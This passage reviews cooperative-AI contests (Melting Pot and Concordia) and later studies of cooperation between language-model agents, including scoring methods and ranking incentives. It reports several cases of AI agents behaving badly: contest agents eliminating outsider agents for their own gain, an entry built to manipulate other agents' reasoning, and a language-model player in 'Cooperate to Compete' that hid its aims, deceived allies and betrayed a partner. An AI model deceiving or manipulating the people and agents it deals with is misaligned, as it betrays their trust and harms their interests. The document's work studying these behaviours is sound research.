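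In Territory: Rooms, the winning agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing paint. If a neighbour did not do the same, they classified it as a background agent. They later broke through walls to claim more territory and attacked any background agents they could reach. In the prisoner's dilemma game, they collected red items, which represent defection, whenever they saw any.

In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the rest went to eat apples. The cleaners also left the river if they saw enough other players there. Leaving the cleaning to others is not always antisocial. Agapiou and colleagues noted that in one of the public scenarios, the background agents clean most of the time and rarely eat, so the focal agents add most to total welfare by eating the apples. Judging whether free-riding does harm therefore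 requires looking at everyone's rewards.

Other teams saw the same advantage in distinguishing their own agents from others. The team rookie wanted its agents to cooperate with one another in the prisoner's dilemma and, if necessary, defect against everyone else. MeltingTeam also considered this strategy ideal, but found it too hard to recognise fellow focal agents from the images alone. It therefore trained its agents simply to cooperate.

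Videos of the entries showed where this could lead. In one, two focal agents in the territory game eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory between them. Here is how that could raise a team's score, with invented numbers and baselines that earn 10 and 35:

| Invented example | Each of two focal agents | Background agent | Total | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three share the territory | 30 | 30 | 90 | 0.8 |
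| Focal agents eliminate the third | 40 | 0 | 80 | 1.2 |

The total falls because the attackers destroy some walls, which then earn nothing for anyone. Yet the entry rises from below the best baseline to above it.

The organisers could have foreseen something like this. In one public scenario, a background agent does nothing, and Agapiou and colleagues had noted in 2022 that any player could easily remove it, leaving eight players instead of nine to split the territory. Across the contest, teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, especially teams that used hand-written rules. These teams' agents favoured insiders at outsiders' expense, a danger that Dafoe and colleagues had described in 2020.

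Trivedi and colleagues recognized that they had not allowed for teams writing rules to exploit the difference between focal and background agents. They had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit it. They also concluded that they should have ranked entries on each game separately, because the top two teams did very well in a few games and very badly in others. They also thought the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones, which would have helped teams that tailored their agents to the public scenarios.

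Their last lesson was to use several measures of social welfare, which would have discouraged antisocial play. In the invented example, the total, the lowest payoff and the product of the payoffs are all higher when the agents share the territory. Many of the same organisers ran the 2024 contest, which used agents based on language models.

### Looking behind the scores

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked whether the best entries had also been the most cooperative. Two of the contest's organisers, Trivedi and Joel Leibo, were co-authors. The team used a measurement layout, a Bayesian model that infers an agent's separate abilities from its scores on tasks labelled by what they require. Similarly, a pupil's marks on each exam question can show that she is good at algebra but poor at geometry, if we know which subject each question tests.

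The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios for the presence or absence of 16 demands. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only demands that went with lower scores, on the reasoning that a real demand should make a task harder. This left seven, among them reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions and coping as a visitor. The model predicts an entry's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by multiplying seven factors:

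predicted score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇

If a scenario makes a particular demand, the factor is the entry's ability to meet it, a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the factor is the entry's "base chance", which reflects how well it does without that demand. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability doesn't make up for a complete lack of another. The model starts with every level of each ability equally likely, then uses the observed scores to estimate which levels are most probable.

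For example, the top entry had an estimated base chance of 0.84 and an estimated reciprocity of 0.42, compared with 0.76 and 0.65 for one of the lower-scoring entries. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the formula gives the top entry about 0.29 and the lower-scoring one 0.15. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, it gives them 0.14 and 0.13, so the top entry's lead almost disappears.

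Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely. High-scoring entries tended to have a high base chance, so they did well where cooperation was not needed. Some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The pattern also appeared in several entries that had learned their behaviour, which suggests that banning hand-written rules would not have solved the problem.

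A high base chance could mean that a team exploited the scoring, but it could also reflect general competence, such as finding apples quickly. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, which makes the corresponding abilities hard to estimate. The labels also predicted scores poorly for several entries, which Tešić and colleagues left out when they compared abilities.

The model also does not account for which game a scenario belongs to. If an ability is needed mostly in one game, an entry that plays that game badly will seem to lack that ability, whatever the real reason. This may matter for the winner, because an earlier analysis by Trivedi and colleagues, which did account for the game, rated it worst of eight entries at the prisoner's dilemma.

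## The Concordia contest, 2024: testing cooperation between language-model agents

The agents in Melting Pot could not speak, so they could not make promises, negotiate prices or persuade a partner. For the next contest, at NeurIPS 2024, the organisers used agents built on language models. In *The Concordia Contest*, their summary of the competition, they predicted that people would increasingly use personal agents of this kind, making it very important whether the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar people and machines.

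The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) ran the contest with researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London. According to CAIF's *Concordia Contest*, the main goal was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models, and the secondary goal was to find out which designs cooperate best. CAIF held a weekend warm-up hackathon in September 2024 with Apart Research, an AI safety group. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, advertised a $2,000 prize pool for the hackathon. The contest offered $10,000 in prizes and a chance to co-author the contest report. It drew 197 people, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered an agent for the final evaluation.

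### Acting in words

Concordia is software for simulating social situations. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes its design, which is modelled on role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons. In these games one participant, the game master, describes the world and decides what happens in it. In Concordia the game master is a language model. An agent writes what it intends to do in ordinary English, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master determines whether the attempt succeeds, records what happened and sends each agent a description of what it can observe. It also tracks quantities that must stay consistent, such as money, and can stop an agent from spending more than it has.

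The agents are language models too, with program code around them. An agent's full history would not fit into the model's input, so the code picks out relevant memories. It may also ask the model some preliminary questions. The original design has three: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person does in such a situation. The code adds the answers to a final prompt, and the model's reply becomes the agent's action.

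Contestants wrote only this surrounding code. Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model with nine billion parameters, and the organisers limited how often an agent could call it at each step. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) explained in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that this prevented richer teams from winning by using a better model. The contest therefore compared ways of directing one model, and its results provide little evidence about how language models differ.

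Each agent played a character whose memories, personality and social position the contestants did not know in advance. As in Melting Pot, the organisers supplied the background agents and tested entries in resident and visitor modes. Some background agents were naively generous, some were stubborn, and others cooperated only if their partners did.

### Five games

The contest had five substrates. In the reality show, contestants play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and can talk before they choose. In pub coordination, friends with different favourite pubs want to spend the evening together, but a pub may close without everyone knowing. In haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices. In state formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and each must also win over influential people at home.

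The fifth substrate, labour collective action, is about workers deciding each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but strikers lose their pay. Suppose there are five workers, a day's work pays 2, and a strike by at least three of them wins a rise worth 4 to all five. With these invented numbers, a worker's payoff for the day is:

| Other workers on strike | If this worker strikes | If this worker keeps working |
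|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 6 |

All five workers do better if everyone strikes (4 each) than if nobody does (2 each). But a worker gains by striking only when exactly two others strike. With fewer, the strike fails, and with more, it succeeds anyway. An agent therefore has to find out what its colleagues intend and perhaps persuade a few of them. Because the dispute lasts several days, the strikers can also put pressure on anyone who stayed at work.

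Trivedi and colleagues had concluded from Melting Pot that a contest should use several measures of social welfare. The Concordia organisers again ranked agents by their own returns, but tried to build scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that agents were sometimes tempted to defect, but wrote that defecting typically lowered the defector's own score as well. Some of the final scenarios included partners who would not cooperate, to test whether an agent could protect itself.

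Several teams still looked for an advantage over outsiders. One team described the contest as zero-sum and built an agent that repeated other agents' statements in altered form to manipulate their reasoning. Two others, Sherlock and Secret AIgent, tried to detect copies of themselves, much as the winning Melting Pot team had done. They finished 23rd and 20th of the 26 agents in the first ranking.

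### Scores on unfamiliar scenarios

The organisers tested the entries on 14 scenarios that contestants had not seen. These were new versions of the same five games, with different settings and numbers of players, so the agents did not have to cope with an entirely new kind of problem. To compare scenarios, Smith and colleagues rescaled each agent's score:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

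The average score was 0.426. Averages for individual scenarios varied widely, and one was close to 0.9. Scores measured payoffs, not how often agents cooperated. In the invented strike, for example, the highest payoff, 6, goes to a worker who stays on the job while the others strike, so if five workers all struck, each would score only 0.67. The average also cannot be compared with a Melting Pot score, for which 0 and 1 marked the worst and best baseline agents.

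Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it would require, which prevented them from fitting the labels to the results. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. But with only five games, it is hard to separate the effect of an ability from the effect of the game that requires it. Smith and colleagues list persuasion as a requirement of every game except haggling, and following conventions as a requirement only of the reality show. A low score in the reality show could have another cause, such as confusing rules.

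Smith and colleagues also estimated each agent's separate abilities with a measurement layout, the kind of model that Tešić and colleagues had applied to Melting Pot. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from a preset baseline called the "rational agent", and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The measurement layout predicted new scores about as well as a simple linear regression, and for some agents it was less accurate than guessing their average score.

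The organisers published two different counts of successful entries. The Cooperative AI Foundation reported that 15 did better than its best baseline, while Smith and colleagues found that only five did significantly better. The count of 15 matches the ranking, in which even a small lead counts. The count of five includes only entries whose lead was too large to put down to chance, according to a statistical model that allows for some scenarios being harder than others.

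The ranking used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In the first round, entries met the organisers' agents rather than one another, so a "match" between two entries was a comparison of their results. On the standard scale, a gap of d points between two ratings predicts the higher-rated entry's share of wins, with a draw counting as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The leading entry, Megamind, had a rating of 1588, and the baseline, the rational agent, had 1477. This 111-point gap gives Megamind an expected score of about 0.65, so the baseline would still do better in roughly a third of comparisons. The 15th-place entry had a rating of 1480, which gives it an expected score of just over 0.50 against the baseline.

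### A new winner in the final

The five highest-rated entries then played one another and the rational agent. Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with an agent that had placed fourth in the first round. Megamind came last, below the baseline.

Cha described his idea as inferring the common ground between the other agents while still considering his own agent's expected profit. In haggling, for instance, the agent would look for prices that both merchants could accept, then prefer those that earned it more. The runner-up, by Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel, first worked out what the other agents were like and what the rules seemed to be, then asked the model to reason as a trusted adviser. Hyeonggeun Yun's third-placed agent gave every possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. Megamind had a set of "expert" personalities and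 picked whichever seemed best against its current opponents.

These entries differed in many ways, so the result does not show how much of Cha's success came from his central idea. The result also depended on the organisers' choice of ranking method. Smith and colleagues recalculated the first round under several other rules. Copeland's method gives an entry one point for every rival it beats more often than not, and half a point for a tie, so a narrow advantage over a rival counts as much as a large one. Ranked Pairs builds an order from the most decisive head-to-head results and leaves out any weaker result that would contradict it. An experimental rule treats every run of a scenario as a separate election instead of averaging the runs first.

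| Entry | First round: Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Run by run | Final: Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
| Kulandaivel's agent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
| Cha's agent | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Yun's agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |

Cha's agent would have missed the final under Ranked Pairs or the run-by-run rule. Fifteen entries ranked above the baseline under Elo, compared with 13 under Copeland's method or Ranked Pairs. Smith and colleagues' statement that the top three agents were consistently the strongest under all the ranking methods is true of the final but not of the first round.

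Cha's victory in the final is secure by this test, because Elo and the three voting rules all put the same three agents first, second and third. Megamind's collapse is less certain, because it did worse under Elo than under the voting rules, which placed it fourth and the rational agent last.

### Limits of the test

Much of the apparent poor cooperation may have been due to the weakness of a small model. Smith and colleagues reported that agents lost track of their goals, acted selfishly or failed to produce a meaningful answer. Contestants complained that agents would say one thing in conversation and then do another. Some contestants had tried larger models during development, but the official results cover only Gemma 2 9B.

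Several contestants also said their agents had done much better on the development scenarios than on the final ones. Smith and colleagues accepted that this might be overfitting, where teams had tuned their code to the scenarios they could practise on. If so, the low scores are partly a result of how teams prepared, and such agents could do better.

The test changed while teams were working on it. In the survey after the contest, contestants mentioned that the evaluation model had changed, which disrupted their earlier comparisons. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a copy of the software's release notes, the developers added the state formation game on 19 October, about a month after development began. On 13 November, two days before the development phase closed, they fixed an error that had hidden some outcomes from some players.

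Software skill seems to have mattered a lot under these conditions. Contestants who rated themselves highly at working with open-source code tended to finish much higher (a correlation of −0.95 with rank, where 1 is first place). Greater knowledge of game theory was weakly correlated with finishing lower (+0.20). These figures are rough, because only 20 teams answered the survey and 14 of them felt held back by a lack of computing power.

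Smith and colleagues also had a language model read the transcripts and describe how agents behaved, which adds another source of error. In one haggling scene, a merchant called Maeve tells a buyer that she paid two coins for each of her bruised apples, then offers them for one and a half, and then for one and a quarter. The model's summary describes her flexibility favourably and calls the deal pragmatic. If Maeve was telling the truth, she was selling at a loss, and giving way that easily is not much better bargaining than refusing to move at all.

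### When a ranking rewards spite

Caspar Oesterheld, who had written *Foundations of Cooperative AI* with Conitzer, identified a more general problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026). If contestants play one another and the prize depends on rank, each can gain by making a rival do worse. Suppose an agent with 50 points can take 5 points from a rival with 52 by giving up 1 of its own. It would have no reason to do this if prizes were proportional to points, but under a ranking it would benefit by finishing ahead, 49 to 47.

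With only two contestants, this incentive turns any game into pure conflict, even if the game's own payoffs reward cooperation. It weakens as the field grows, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival. Oesterheld thought it was probably minor in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, but could matter more in complex games.

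His remedy is to divide the contestants at random into two groups. Each contestant plays only against members of the other group and is ranked only within its own, so nobody can improve their position by hurting an opponent. This gives organisers less information, because with 40 contestants, each meets about 20 opponents instead of 39. Readers might also combine the two lists into a single ranking, which would bring back the incentive to hurt opponents if people cared about the combined ranking. Organisers could prevent this by publishing less about the scores, but it would then be harder to see whether the second-best strategy was nearly as good as the best.

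The argument applies directly to the Concordia final, where five agents played one another for ranked prizes. There is no sign that spite decided the result, and teams had to submit their agents without knowing whom they would meet. But the ranking still gave them an incentive for spite. Oesterheld's remedy would hardly have worked with five entries, because each would have met only two or three others. The organisers could have followed the same principle by testing the finalists against agents from the twenty eliminated teams.

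In the first round, and throughout Melting Pot, each entry played only with the organisers' background agents and copies of itself. Hurting a background agent could not lower a rival's ranking, so contestants had no incentive for spite. The Melting Pot entries that seized territory from background agents did so for their own gain, and Oesterheld's remedy would not have prevented that.

### Newer software and newer models

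DeepMind released Concordia 2.0 in July 2025, after the contest had run on version 1.8.9. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, in which the game master, like the players, is built from interchangeable parts. A researcher whose agent keeps failing at negotiation can replace only the part that makes plans and see whether the result improves. Researchers can also choose whether agents act in turn or all at once. The framework is now used outside AI laboratories as well. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced a web tool for building Concordia simulations without writing code.

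The 2024 scores are now badly out of date as a measure of what language models can do. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), agents play a game of conquest in which they can negotiate privately and lie. In one match, a player hid its aims from one ally, persuaded that ally to attack another, pretended to forgive a betrayal and then turned on its remaining partner to win. The player had no trouble with persuasion, which Gemma's agents had found so difficult, but used it mostly to exploit its allies.

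Better reasoning has not made models cooperate more. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) reports on CoopEval, a test in which six language models made more than 50,000 decisions across five games. Recent models consistently defected when they played a social dilemma only once, whether or not they reasoned first. The average score in the social dilemmas was 0.072, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation). Defecting gives a player the higher payoff in a single round, so the low score does not reflect a lack of ability.

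Changing the rules had a large effect:

| Rule added to the game | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Agents see a partner's recent record | 0.321 |
| The same agents meet repeatedly | 0.587 |
| Agents may let a mediator choose for them | 0.695 |
| Agents may agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 |

All four additions can in theory sustain cooperation between selfish players, but the models did best with contracts, which make the new incentives explicit, and worst with reputation, which requires them to interpret a partner's past behavior. When Tewolde's team also showed them the records of the partner's earlier partners, the score fell to 0.227. The team tried only one or two versions of each addition, and a reputation system with an agreed standard of good conduct might do better.

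Explicit instructions can also help. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents played a repeated bidding game in which both would save money by bidding low. Their prompt told them to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a partner who did the same and punish one who took advantage. In ten-round runs, they learned to reach the outcome that was best for the pair. Tewolde objects that nobody can count on such prompts when agents come from many companies, because some developers will leave them out.

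Two contestants from 2024, Tewolde and Akash Kundu, worked together on this research. The contest's scores soon became outdated, but the foundation's main aim had been to get people to study the problem, and some of those the contest attracted continued to do so.
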